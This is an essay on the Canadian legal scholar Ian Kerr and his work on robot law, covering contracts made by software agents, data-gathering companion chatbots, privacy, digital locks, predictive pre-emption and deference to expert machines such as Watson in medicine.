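# Ian Kerr on Robot Law and Legal Responsibility for AI

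## Ian Kerr's career and his early work on software agents and chatbots, 1999–2005

Ian Kerr (1965–2019) was a Canadian philosopher and lawyer who studied what happens to legal and ethical responsibility when people hand tasks to machines. *Ian Kerr 1965-2019* (2019), an obituary by his friend Michael Froomkin, reprints Kerr's comic account of his youth. Kerr writes that he nearly became a dentist, then noticed that all his electives in his science degree had been in philosophy and enrolled in an honors philosophy program instead. He went to law school while finishing a doctorate in philosophy. His dissertation dealt with legal fictions, the things a court pretends are true to reach a result.

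After first working at the University of Western Ontario, Kerr joined the law faculty of the University of Ottawa in 2000. A year later he took up its Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology, and he also held appointments in medicine, philosophy and information studies. He taught contract law and a course called The Laws of Robotics, and led On the Identity Trail, a large research project on anonymity and privacy. He died on August 27, 2019, of complications from cancer, according to the University of Ottawa.

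### Robot law as a field

Robot law is the study of how law should treat robots and AI systems, and the people who make, own and use them. Kerr used "robot" broadly to mean any machine system that acts on information with some independence, including programs without a body. He founded the annual conference We Robot with Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. The conference first met in Miami in 2012 and did much to shape the field.

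Papers from the early meetings went into Calo, Froomkin and Kerr's *Robot Law* (2016). Its fourteen chapters fall into five parts: starting points, responsibility, social and ethical meaning, law enforcement, and war. The contributors include lawyers, engineers, philosophers and serving members of the military. Kerr co-wrote two chapters, one on expert robots and one on killer robots. In the opening chapter, Neil Richards and William Smart warn against what they call the android fallacy, the habit of judging a robot by how human it looks. For example, the liability of a driverless car's maker should not depend on whether the software is hidden in the dashboard or housed in a mechanical chauffeur at the wheel.

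Nuno Sousa e Silva, reviewing *Robot Law* for the journal *SCRIPTed* (2016), called the collection remarkable and especially admired the chapter on automated law enforcement. He had mild reservations. Some of the texts had appeared before, and he thought Kerr and his co-author Katie Szilagyi had argued for a treaty on killer robots without saying much about what it should contain. He also noted that the book was not the first of its kind, although iankerr.ca's *Books* page describes it that way. Ugo Pagallo's *The Laws of Robots* had come out in 2013. *Robot Law: Volume II* (2025), edited by Calo, Froomkin and Kristen Thomasen, appeared six years after Kerr's death. Thomasen, who replaced him as an editor, had written the first volume's chapter on robots in police interrogation.

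### Contracts that no person knew about

Kerr began working on the subject in the late 1990s, when the Uniform Law Conference of Canada, which drafts model statutes for the provinces to adopt, commissioned him to work out whether computers could enter into contracts. He wrote a study paper and expanded it into a long article, *Spirits in the Material World* (1999).

Kerr was considering software agents, programs that act for a person without approval of each step. His examples included Kasbah, an experimental marketplace at the MIT Media Lab. A user created a buying or selling agent and gave it a target price, a limit and a deadline. Buying agents raised their bids over time along a curve the user picked, which was linear for an "anxious" buyer, quadratic for a "cool-headed" one and exponential for a "frugal" one. Selling agents answered yes or no. In the early trial, people still completed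 the exchange themselves, and all of them had accepted the same rules on joining. Kerr was interested in future open networks where agents would meet without shared rules, pay electronically and close deals that no person reviewed.

At common law, a contract is an agreement between persons who each intend to take on legal obligations. A program is not a legal person and has no intentions. This does not matter with a vending machine, because the owner has set the goods and the price in advance and has in effect made a standing offer to anyone with coins. But Kerr expected newer software to generate the terms itself. If the user does not know that the program has made an offer, or on what terms, it is hard to say whose offer it is.

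Kerr considered the common lawyers' standard reply that courts, since *Smith v. Hughes* (1871), have held people to what their conduct would lead a reasonable observer to believe, whatever they privately intended. He accepted this for software that merely passes on its user's decisions. He thought it failed where the program starts a deal in a way its user neither knew of nor predicted, since the user has then done nothing that looks like assent to those terms.

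This is the weakest step in the article. Switching on a program that can buy things is conduct too, and a seller may reasonably rely on it. Kerr said nearly the same thing some pages later, when he compared the user to someone who signs a contract without reading it and still has to honor it. So there is less doubt about whether a contract exists than he first suggested. It is still hard to decide when the user should be able to get out of the contract.

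Suppose a woman tells her shopping agent to buy twelve light bulbs for under $40, and it orders twelve boxes at $38 each, for a total of $456.

Most of the legislation that Kerr examined treats the program as a tool, so whatever it sends counts as sent by its user. Under that rule the woman owes $456. Kerr saw the sense in this, because the user chooses the program and can monitor it, and so controls the risk better than the seller does. But he objected that the rule had no limit. The American and Canadian drafts of 1999 both let a person cancel after making a mistake while dealing with a merchant's system, if the system offered no chance to correct it and the person reported it promptly. Neither gave relief for a mistake by the person's own software. A seller who noticed that the order was absurd and accepted it anyway would also be protected, because the law of mistake helps people who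 were mistaken, and the tool rule treats the program's message as the user's own.

He did not expect such errors to be rare, citing an estimate that a program of a million lines starts with about 20,000 faults, still has 2,000 after testing and fails about 200 times a year. Even a faultless program could surprise its owner. A factory's software agent, instructed to avoid shortages, keep inventory low and favor certain suppliers, might balance these instructions and agree to a contract that followed logically from them but that nobody wanted.

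If the program were a legal person, it would owe the debt and the woman would owe nothing, leaving the seller with a claim against something with no money. The American lawyer Curtis Karnow had proposed to solve this with a "Turing Registry", which would certify programs and charge a premium that rose with their intelligence. Kerr granted that legislators could make programs legal persons, since the law already treats corporations and even ships that way, but he found no good reason to. Software has no interests to protect, and he likened it to toasters and fridges. It also changes as it runs and can be on several machines at once, so it might be impossible to say which program owed the debt. And traders willing to register their software could more cheaply sign an agreement about it. Air Canada later came close to arguing that its website chatbot was a legal person, after the chatbot gave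 a passenger wrong advice about fares. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its site.

Kerr chose a middle course, applying the law of agency by analogy. In law, an agent can change the legal position of another person, the principal, within the limits of the authority the principal has given. Kerr first drew on ancient Rome, where slaves were not legal persons but handled most of the city's commerce. He also drew a warning from Roman law, under which a master who had not authorized a slave's bargain could enforce it against the other side without being bound by it himself. Modern agency law is more careful, and it suited Kerr's purpose because an agent does not need the capacity to make its own contracts, so even a child can be one. He proposed that legislators deem software an agent for dealings between the user and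 third parties, but leave out the duties that human agents and principals owe each other, which make little sense for a program.

For the light bulbs, a court would then start from what the woman had authorized, which was one purchase under $40. She might still have to pay if she had set up the agent with her card and shop account in a way that made bulk orders look normal, because the agent would then have apparent authority, which she could not deny afterward. If the seller knew of her limit, she would owe nothing. If she decided she wanted the twelve boxes, she could ratify the purchase, or adopt it after the fact. Kerr noticed that this last rule had a useful side effect. A principal cannot ratify a purchase if the seller did not know the principal existed, so users would have a reason to make it obvious that a program was doing the buying.

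In ordinary cases, then, agency law and the tool rule will often give the same answer. They differ when the seller could tell that something had gone wrong. The analogy also leaves a gap that Kerr did not close. If a human agent misleads a seller about the agent's authority, the seller can sue the agent. Suing a program is pointless, so an innocent seller bears the loss whenever the user escapes liability.

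Kerr later recalled that he won the debate in the Canadian drafters' working group over the name "electronic agent" but lost the one over whether such an agent was more than an instrument. Under section 21 of the Uniform Electronic Commerce Act, a contract may be formed by the interaction of an electronic agent with a person or with another electronic agent. The official notes describe the electronic agent as a tool, not an agent in law. Kerr still called the Canadian approach elegant because it does without a separate rule attributing the program's acts to its user. He also thought the wording of section 21 flexible enough to cover a program that works more like an intermediary than an instrument, but he faulted the Act for ignoring mistakes that the software itself makes. *Robot Law*, a column on the legal website Slaw, said more bluntly that the section "papered over" the question of intent.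 Kerr and the criminologist Valerie Steeves noted in *Virtual Playgrounds and Buddybots* (2005) that Ontario, British Columbia and several other provinces had adopted the section.

Statutes from this period are still in force. Nearly every American state has enacted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of the terms. Courts have mostly continued to treat software as a tool. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), trading programs on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange had made trades at about 250 times the market rate after a technical failure. The Court of Appeal held the contracts valid, and it looked at the human programmer's state of mind to decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake. By contrast, the United Nations Commission on International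 Trade Law's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) contains very nearly the limit Kerr asked for in 1999. Under the Model Law, a party cannot rely on an automated system's action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that. The Model Law is not binding until a state enacts it.

Consumers can now use such programs to shop. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can make purchases through any accounts the user connects, and on December 2, 2026 the company opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, *Fortune* reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). Kerr assumed that because people program such software, its instructions would never be ambiguous, and that courts could therefore skip the question of whether it had acted reasonably or in good faith. The instructions can now be ambiguous, because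 people give them to agents in ordinary sentences. "Twelve light bulbs for under $40" could, at a stretch, mean twelve boxes. A court that applied Kerr's proposal today would first have to interpret the instruction, much as it would with a human assistant.

### Friendly bots and consent

The agents Kerr wrote about in 1999 dealt with merchants on a user's behalf, but by 2004 he was writing about software that merchants used to deal with customers. *Bots, Babes and the Californication of Commerce* (2004) is about programs that chat with customers. In *Journal Articles*, Kerr summarized its claim that such programs can simulate familiarity and so weaken people's ability to make informed choices. He took the argument further in 2005, in a paper on "BuddyBots" with Marcus Bornfreund and in the article with Steeves, which is about children between nine and 14.

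Kerr's argument relies mainly on two programs. Nicole was a customer service representative on the website of the company NativeMinds. It answered questions by matching their patterns to prepared answers, and when Kerr asked whether its thinking was real, it replied with a quip about neurons firing. ELLEgirlBuddy worked over instant messaging for the teen magazine *ELLEgirl*. Its maker, ActiveBuddy, gave it the character of a redheaded sixteen-year-old in San Francisco who liked kickboxing and worried about her body. ActiveBuddy's general chatbot, SmarterChild, had more than 17 million users at its height, according to the Computer History Museum's *SmarterChild*.

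Steeves and Kerr described how such a bot collects personal data. Because the user starts the conversation, ActiveBuddy could call its method a "fully opt-in, pull model" and contrast it with spam. The bot then shares details about its invented family and feelings, and a teenager responds with real ones. ActiveBuddy's software logs every exchange and stores details of the user's moods and schedule for later conversations. As this repeats, the imitation of friendship improves, the user confides more, and the profile grows. The commercial aim was for users to give the bot's product recommendations the same weight as a friend's.

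Kerr argued that people who chose to chat with ActiveBuddy's bots had not thereby agreed to let the company build profiles of them. Canadian privacy principles require an organization to state why it collects information, to obtain informed consent, and to collect no more than the stated purpose needs. ActiveBuddy's stated purpose was to "enhance your experience". Steeves and Kerr wrote that most users had no idea that the logs existed. They doubted that a privacy policy would fix this, citing a survey in which 57 percent of adults wrongly believed that a site would not share their data if it had a privacy policy. The argument was stronger for children, because a Canadian court would probably hold that a person under 18 cannot give this consent without a parent.

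There are two complaints here. The first is that users are ignorant, which a plain notice could in principle fix. The second is that the bot manufactures the trust on which users then act, and a notice might not change that. The robot ethicist Kate Darling singled out the second complaint in a short review in Jotwell's memorial collection, *Ian Kerr 1965-2019*, and thought it had become more important as voice assistants entered people's homes.

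The evidence in 2005 was thin, though. Steeves and Kerr relied on the companies' stated aims and on sample conversations. They did not measure whether people disclose more to a friendly bot than to a plain web form. The business was also less formidable than its publicity suggested. According to the Computer History Museum, ActiveBuddy had trouble making money from SmarterChild.

Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), strongly support Kerr's view that a conversation with a program can move people to act, even with their own money at stake. The AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

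Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026) tested something nearer to Kerr's picture of hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, they gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their position on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, whereas a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved it by 21. This counts against the idea that hiding persuasion makes it more effective, but the outcome was a political opinion. Neither experiment measured how much people tell a bot that poses as their friend, and people may guard a settled view on economic policy more closely than the details of a bad week at school. Kerr's complaint about ignorance also does not depend on persuasion, because a company that secretly logs confidences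 has failed to get consent even if its bot never sells anything.

Legislators have concentrated on disclosure. California's Senate Bill 1001, which the *Houston Law Review* comment *I Smell a Bot* describes as a transparency law, restricts the use of bots that hide their artificial identity to sell things or sway votes. A newer California statute, Senate Bill 243, has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person could be misled. They must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. ELLEgirlBuddy would probably fall under that law, but Nicole would not, because the statute exempts bots used only for customer service. The reminder would not have met Kerr's objection to either bot. Many of ELLEgirlBuddy's users may have known that it was a program, but they did not know that the company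 kept the transcript.

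## Privacy, digital locks and prediction, 2003–2019

From about 2003, Kerr wrote more and more about machines that people cannot easily avoid, such as those that identify travelers at checkpoints, stop files from opening, or produce forecasts that other people act on. By contrast, a teenager who tired of ELLEgirlBuddy could close the chat window, and its maker would have nothing more to record.

### Anonymity and chips under the skin

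Kerr led On the Identity Trail, a four-year project that brought together lawyers, philosophers, engineers and cryptographers. According to Kerr's *My Submission to the Canadian Copyright Consultation 2009* (2009), the project's grant from the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada was one of the largest the council had ever made. The project's best-known book is *Lessons from the Identity Trail* (2009), which Kerr edited with Steeves and the lawyer Carole Lucock. Contributors compared the law on anonymity in Canada, the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Italy, and found no general right to be anonymous in any of them. Each country protected anonymity only in some circumstances, and governments were reducing that protection by demanding identification more often. The US Supreme Court, for example, protects anonymous political pamphlets, but since 2004 it has let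 states punish people who refuse to give their names during a lawful police stop.

People also give up anonymity by consenting to it. In a chapter with Jennifer Barrigar, Katie Black and Jacquelyn Burkell, Kerr discussed a notice at a Canadian airport that in effect made passengers choose between volunteering for a search and missing their flight. Kerr and his co-authors thought that Canadian privacy law required real and continuing consent, and that companies and governments were exploiting known biases in human judgment to get something less. Margot Kaminski, writing in Jotwell, connects the chapter to Kerr's later essay *The Devil Is in the Defaults* (2017). Facebook's 2009 controls let users choose an audience for each new post, but the company had set names and profile pictures to "everyone", knowing that most people never change a default. Kerr wanted the law to make the strictest privacy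 setting the default. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, comes close to this by barring services from opening personal data to an indefinite number of people by default.

*The Internet of People?*, Kerr's own chapter in the book, is about radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips that a doctor can place under the skin. The VeriChip, the main product of the time, was a glass capsule about the size of a grain of rice. It had no battery, so it drew power from the radio field of a nearby reader, which induced a current in the chip's coil. The chip then transmitted a 16-digit number, which a hospital could look up in a database to find the patient's records.

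Responsibility for such a chip was divided among several agencies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission dealt with its radio emissions and the Food and Drug Administration with its safety as a medical device. In Canada, Industry Canada and Health Canada had the corresponding roles, and privacy commissioners oversaw the database. The arrangement had a gap, because the Food and Drug Administration had decided in 2002 that the same chip was not a medical device if people used it for security or payment. A Barcelona nightclub soon let customers pay for drinks with their chips.

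Kerr worried more about a network of readers, which no regulator was responsible for considering. A person consents to the implant once, but any compatible reader can pick up the number for years afterward. A shop that recorded the same number on two different days would know that a customer had come back, even if it didn't know the customer's name. Implants never became common enough to test this. The VeriChip's maker stopped selling it in 2010, and phones now do most of the tracking, though people can leave a phone at home, unlike an implant.

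### Locks that leave no choice

Copyright owners use digital locks, which are technical restrictions on files and devices, to control how people copy and use their works. Kerr first objected to these locks on privacy grounds. In a 2004 article, he and Jane Bailey pointed out that a system that checks whether a reader has paid can also record what the reader opens. In 2005 he complained that Canada's plan to outlaw lock-breaking contained "not one word" about this. Michael Geist, who edited the book containing that complaint, notes in Jotwell that the law Parliament passed in 2012 does let people break a lock to protect their personal information.

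By 2009 Kerr had a broader objection to digital locks. In *Robot Law Is Taking Over*, he compared them to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which limit what people can do with robots by programming the robots instead of instructing the people. He called this a system of "automated permissions". Amazon had just demonstrated such a system by remotely deleting copies of George Orwell's *1984* from its customers' Kindles.

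*Digital Locks and the Automation of Virtue*, a chapter in Geist's *From Radical Extremism to Balanced Copyright* (2010), contains the full argument. Kerr started from Aristotle's view that virtue is a settled disposition to act well, guided by practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a situation calls for. People acquire both through practice. They cannot practice choosing well unless they could also choose badly, and a lock that makes wrongdoing impossible removes that option. Kerr concluded that if governments backed digital locks and owners put them everywhere, people would behave correctly but have trouble becoming virtuous.

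One of his examples was a Loblaws shopping cart whose wheels locked at the edge of the store's property. Kerr had parked several hundred meters beyond that point, so he carried what he could. The lock could not distinguish him from a thief, and he had no way to explain that he would bring the cart back.

Kerr was right that preventing a theft does not make anyone virtuous, but it does not make anyone less virtuous either, because people can be honest without having the chance to steal. In *Temptation and Easy Virtue*, the philosopher Roderick Long rejects the idea that virtue requires a struggle with temptation. Whether someone deserves credit for being honest depends partly on what they did in the past and would do in other circumstances. A bank customer who would leave the money alone if the vault were open is already honest, and locking the vault does not change that.

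This reply works less well for people who are still learning. If what someone did in the past matters, the person must have had some chances to do wrong, and a child who had always been prevented from doing wrong would have had none. Real children, however, can lie, break promises and refuse to share, whatever locks are placed on music files. Kerr's claim about moral development therefore requires locks to be nearly universal, as he acknowledged by writing about a "widespread" strategy, and he offered no evidence that the locks of 2010 had made anyone worse at moral judgment. Nobody should want to preserve every choice for practice, either. *Assessing Digital Preemption (and the Future of Law Enforcement?)* (2011) gives the example of cars that brake automatically before a collision, and a driver can become considerate without having the option of hitting a pedestrian.

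Kerr's argument about practical wisdom is stronger. Good judgment sometimes means seeing that a rule should give way, but a lock does not allow exceptions. A teacher may have a legal right to copy a short film clip for a class, but the lock on the disc blocks lawful and unlawful copying alike. Bill C-32, the Canadian proposal Kerr was criticizing, would have made it illegal to break the lock even for many uses that copyright law allows. Karen Levy adds in Jotwell that a lock enforces the rule that suits its owner, which may differ from the rule citizens would have agreed on democratically. Neither point depends on locks affecting anyone's character.

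### Acting on a forecast

A digital lock stops everybody, but an institution with a good enough forecast can stop only the people it expects to cause trouble. Kerr's *Prediction, Pre-Emption, Presumption* (2013) argues that this apparent improvement brings a different problem, a point he developed in a shorter article with Jessica Earle the same year.

Kerr approached prediction through Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who in 1897 described law as a prediction of what courts will do. Holmes asked his readers to imagine a "bad man" who does not care about morality and wants to know only what will happen to him if he acts. For that man's purposes, a lawyer who can answer the question has told him what the law is. *On the path to AI* (Grant and Wischik, 2020) compares Holmes's view of law to machine learning. Kerr drew attention to who is predicting whom. Holmes's lawyer predicts the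 behavior of courts so that a client can decide what to do, whereas modern systems more often predict the behavior of individuals so that an institution can decide what to do with them.

Kerr and Earle distinguished three kinds of prediction. A consequential prediction tells people what is likely to follow from their own actions, as when a lawyer advises a client. A preferential prediction estimates what someone will like, as when Amazon recommends a book. A preemptive prediction estimates what will happen if a person is free to do something, in order to narrow that person's options. Parole offices use preemptive predictions to decide how closely to supervise people, and lenders use them to turn applicants away. The kind depends on how a prediction is used, so one piece of software can produce all three. For example, a credit score is consequential when it helps a borrower see how to get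 a cheaper loan, and preemptive when a bank uses it to refuse a loan.

Kerr and Earle's clearest example was a no-fly list compiled with predictive software. Suppose ten million people want to fly and ten of them are planning an attack. The software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. The list then contains nine attackers and about 10,000 people who were planning nothing. Fewer than one in a thousand people on the list are dangerous, even though the software is right about 99.9 percent of all passengers.

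Kerr's objection does not depend on those errors. He and Earle write that prediction "replaces the need for proof". Someone accused of a crime hears the evidence, can answer it before an impartial judge, receives reasons and can appeal. A traveler on a secret list has none of these protections. The traveler also has an unusually difficult case to make, because no alibi or other evidence can show what a person would not have done in the future. And because grounded travelers never board, their behavior on the plane can never show that the forecast was wrong.

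American courts have accepted part of this. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government had denied due process to Americans on its No Fly List by refusing even to confirm that they were on it. The government then began to tell citizens their status and, in some cases, to give reasons. But in *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the revised procedure and ruled that the list's criteria were not too vague merely because they required officials to predict crimes.

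Kerr oversimplified when he described a legal system turning from punishing past acts to prevention. Judges have long refused bail to defendants they expect to flee, and health officials quarantine people who have harmed nobody. Strictly speaking, the presumption of innocence restricts criminal punishment, which includes neither refusing bail nor quarantine. Kerr and Earle anticipated this objection, arguing that the presumption also expresses a wider moral principle that institutions should not assume certain things about people without evidence those people can test. On that reading, a no-fly list is objectionable because it does not provide the lawyer, judge and stated reasons that a bail hearing does.

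This supports better procedures more than it supports limits on prediction itself. Kerr wanted both considered. He warned against treating the matter as only a question of system design and asked whether some predictions should be off limits no matter how fairly an institution makes them, but he offered no concrete solutions. *Big Data and Due Process* proposed a procedural framework for redress when predictive analysis harms someone.

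European law has since moved in both directions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated check rated the customer a poor credit risk. The EU's Court of Justice held that people in this position have a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Such an explanation gives them something to contest, as Kerr and Earle had asked.

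The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act goes further. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use software to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about neighborhoods rather than individuals. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for national security, so it may well not cover the no-fly lists that worried Kerr and Earle.

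### Observation with no observer

Most of these systems also collect information, and a company or an agency may say that no employee looks at it. Kerr had an early interest in what counts as looking. In *R. v. Tessling* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada let police scan the outside of a house for heat without a warrant, and lower courts began to apply the same reasoning to dogs that sniff luggage. Kerr and his student Jena McGill objected in 2007 that the courts were asking only whether the heat or smell was outside the house or bag. A random search of school lockers is quite different from a scan of one house that an informant has already named, even if both pick up only what has escaped into the air. Ryan Calo notes in Jotwell that the Supreme Court cited their article with approval in 2008.

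In those cases a police officer still learned the result, whereas *Schrödinger's Robot* (2019) is about what happens when nobody does. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, had written in 2008 that computer searches do not invade privacy because search programs are not sentient. The legal scholars Bruce Boyden and Matthew Tokson took similar positions, Boyden on wiretap law and Tokson on constitutional limits on searches. On this view, if a program reads a million emails and shows an analyst ten, only the ten raise a privacy question. Defenders of mass data collection by the US National Security Agency had used much the same reasoning, and some had suggested that automation protected privacy by keeping people away from the data.

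Kerr answered with a theory of privacy from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. The philosopher David Matheson had proposed that a person has privacy about a fact with respect to an observer if and only if the observer does not know that fact. Martijn Blaauw, another philosopher, made this a matter of degree. A person has less privacy as an observer learns more facts, and as more observers learn them, and a justified true belief that falls short of full knowledge can be enough to reduce that person's privacy. The definition does not require a human observer, so the question is whether a machine can have beliefs of the right quality.

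Kerr used reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, to argue that software can reduce a person's privacy. On the pure form of this theory, the believer does not need to know that the process is reliable. A cat that recognizes birds on sight can know that there is a bird in the garden without knowing that its eyesight is reliable. Kerr's example was the retailer Target's software, which inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant. A clerk who noticed the cocoa-butter lotion, mineral supplements and bright blue rug in her cart might infer the same. If the clerk's correct guess reduces her privacy, Kerr saw no reason why the software's should not.

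The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars objected that pure reliabilism credits thermometers with knowledge, because they report the temperature reliably, even though they understand nothing about it. Robert Brandom later proposed a softer condition, that an observer must grasp what would support a belief and what the belief would support. Kerr thought that even older robots could meet this condition, and he described Xavier, a robot built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Xavier was never certain where it was, so it assigned a probability to each possible position and revised the probabilities as it moved and took readings. Suppose it gives two corridors equal odds and then detects a door, which its sensors would register 80 percent of the time in the first corridor and 20 percent in the second. The probability that it is in the first corridor rises from 50 to 80 percent.

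Engineers' use of the word "belief" for such a set of probabilities does not settle the philosophical question. Xavier could use its estimate to steer, but it is hard to see how else it grasped reasons. Kerr did not need to claim that it did, since pure reliabilism, together with Blaauw's point that weaker states count, would already have given him his conclusion, though with a very low threshold. He evidently wanted a higher one, because he wrote that Amazon's Alexa and the talking doll Hello Barbie do not themselves reduce anyone's privacy, as they cannot form beliefs. That line is awkward, because a speaker in the bedroom seems a more serious matter for privacy than a robot working out which corridor it is in. Current AI models make the line easier to defend, since they can read a person's mail, answer questions about it and explain the answers, which is much closer to what Brandom had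 in mind than anything Xavier did.

The theory also implies that only true beliefs reduce privacy, which fits poorly with Kerr's work on prediction. If software wrongly concludes that a man is planning an attack, he has lost no privacy about that, though he may be unable to board a plane. Kerr partly allowed for this by arguing only that machines can diminish privacy, leaving the harms and wrongs that follow for a fuller theory. He added that a machine able to act on its conclusions can also violate privacy. As a guide, he proposed a "presumption of ignorance", modeled on the presumption of innocence, under which people may expect others not to know certain things about them.

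Data-protection statutes avoid much of the puzzle because they regulate organizations that collect or use personal information, whether or not an employee looks at it. Posner's view matters more in American law on searches and wiretaps, where Kerr's answer carries a risk he did not discuss. Under American doctrine, people can lose constitutional protection for information they have revealed to a third party. Tokson had denied that automated systems cause a loss of privacy because he wanted to stop the government from arguing that anyone whose email passes through Google's computers has already revealed it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a man's email attachments to known images of child abuse, and an officer opened the files without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled the search unlawful, in part because no Google employee had looked at the attachments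 first.

The government would have had a better case if the software's scan had counted as a full loss of privacy. Matheson's definition lets Kerr deny that it did, because it makes privacy relative to a particular observer. The man had lost some privacy with respect to Google's system but still had it with respect to the officer.

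## Handing expert decisions to machines, 2012–2019

When Google's software matched a man's email attachments to known images of abuse, a police officer still decided what to do next. Kerr also asked when people should let a machine make the decision. He worked on this question with Jason Millar, an engineer and philosopher, and they discussed drafts at the first We Robot conference in 2012. They argued in *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* that once machines do a job better than human experts, people will find it hard to justify staying in control.

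### What makes a machine an expert

Their main example was Watson, the IBM system that beat the two best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM then began testing it in American hospitals, where it searched the medical literature for drugs that might suit a particular cancer patient.

A robot that welds car bodies works well if it does exactly what its programmers expect, but Watson was useful because its answers surprised them. They could not predict these answers from its code alone, because the answers also depended on a huge, changing body of text and on what Watson had learned from earlier corrections. Millar and Kerr compared this to human expertise, since experts know how to do things that they cannot write down as rules. The sociologist Harry Collins had found, for example, that scientists often cannot reproduce an experiment from the published instructions and have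 to work beside someone who has done it. Watson resembled human experts in a weak sense, because its code alone did not explain its success.

They proposed to call a robot an expert when strong evidence shows that it consistently performs a well-defined set of expert tasks with better results, on average, than the average human expert. The robot would not have to explain its answers well. They thought that doctors demonstrate their expertise by explaining their decisions, but that giving explanations is not what makes them experts.

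In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, Richards and Smart (2016) warned against the android fallacy because lawyers understand new technology through metaphors, and the wrong one could have disastrous consequences. Smart had already told Open Rights Group, for *A really fancy hammer with a gun*, that robots would always be tools, however autonomous they became. He and Richards also explained why robots seem unpredictable. A robot's sensors can register a half-degree change in temperature that people do not notice, so it may respond differently to two situations that seem identical to us. We then think it is acting on a whim and start to treat it as a moral agent.

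Millar and Kerr answered that "tool" was becoming inaccurate, and that lawyers kept the word because it fitted familiar categories of liability. They did not show what a court would gain by dropping it. A machine that reads scans better than a person still has no money to pay damages. Kerr had likened software to toasters in 1999, and in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau wrote, citing Richards and Smart, that a machine has no legal agency, so its decisions belong to whoever acts on them. The argument for deferring to machines doesn't need the word "expert" either, since a doctor would have to give a reason for ignoring a reliable blood test, even though nobody calls the test an expert.

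### When the doctor and the machine disagree

That argument starts from evidence-based medicine, the principle that doctors should do what the best available evidence supports. If the evidence shows that a machine diagnoses an illness better than doctors do, using the machine is the evidence-based choice. Millar and Kerr called this the normative pull of evidence. They applied it to diagnosis and driving, but Kerr did not accept a better record as a reason to let machines kill.

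Suppose a doctor and a machine both diagnose a patient in an emergency room. If both are right, no problem arises. If both are wrong, the doctor seems at least as blameworthy as the machine. If only the machine is right, a hospital that followed the doctor will struggle to justify choosing the less reliable expert. If only the doctor is right, overriding the machine saves the patient, which seems to prove that doctors should have the last word.

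Millar and Kerr denied that it proves this. When the doctor has to choose, nobody knows whether the doctor or the machine will turn out to be right, and the doctor may feel equally sure either way. The machine's better record is the only systematic reason to choose one over the other. A doctor who overrides it and succeeds has therefore had moral luck, the philosophers' term for when people are praised or blamed for something they did not control. The argument covers only urgent decisions, where there is no time to compare reasons, and it leaves aside obvious blunders such as Watson's answer on *Jeopardy!* that apparently placed Toronto in the United States.

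Near the end of the chapter they imagined a robot that is right in nine cases out of ten and a human who is right in seven. These rates must cover all cases, not only those where the two disagree, because conflicting diagnoses cannot both be right. In 1,000 cases, the robot is right 900 times and the human 700. Cases that both get right add equally to each total, so the robot alone must be right in exactly 200 more cases than the human alone. The human alone can be right in at most 100 cases, since the robot is wrong in only 100.

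| Result in 1,000 cases | Doctor is right whenever the machine is wrong | Their errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 600 | 630 |
| Only the machine right | 300 | 270 |
| Only the doctor right | 100 | 70 |
| Neither right | 0 | 30 |

Even on the assumption that most favors the doctor, the machine wins by three to one.

This is a good reason to defer only if the doctor has no way to tell the 100 cases from the 300. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 scans come from a new scanner whose images were not in the machine's training data. The machine gets only 10 of them right, while the doctor gets 35, the usual seven in ten. A doctor who overrides the machine on those 50 scans and follows it on the rest will get 925 diagnoses right, up from the machine's 900. The total improves because the doctor has better evidence about those patients than the machine's overall accuracy provides.

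Millar and Kerr replied in advance that experts on both sides of a disagreement usually think the evidence is clearly in their favor. This is a fair warning about confidence, but it does not apply to a measured weakness in the machine. Under the definition of evidence-based medicine they quoted, doctors should also combine research findings with their own clinical expertise when treating individual patients. A doctor needs good evidence of where the machine fails before overriding it, and hospitals can gather that evidence only if people keep checking the machine's work.

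### A diagnosis without reasons

If a human doctor's diagnosis harms a patient, expert witnesses can explain how the doctor reached it, and a judge decides whether it met the standard of care, the skill and caution that negligence law requires. If a machine made the diagnosis, there may be nobody who can explain it. Millar and Kerr thought that product liability, the law on defective goods, fitted badly because the machine had not malfunctioned. It had not exceeded its authority either, as a shopping agent might. The hospital could point only to the machine's track record. They called this a paradox because the evidence that persuades a hospital to delegate to a machine doesn't explain the particular decision that goes wrong. They admitted that one of them, without saying which, was deeply sympathetic to trusting human intuition instead, but they agreed that this would not help a court assign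 liability.

The paradox is less serious than it looks, because the hospital's decision to rely on the machine is separate from the machine's diagnosis. If the machine has a strong record, the hospital has a good defense against the charge that it was careless to rely on it, even if the record does not explain the diagnosis. The patient has the greater difficulty, because someone who suspects that the machine did not account for an important symptom has no witness to question.

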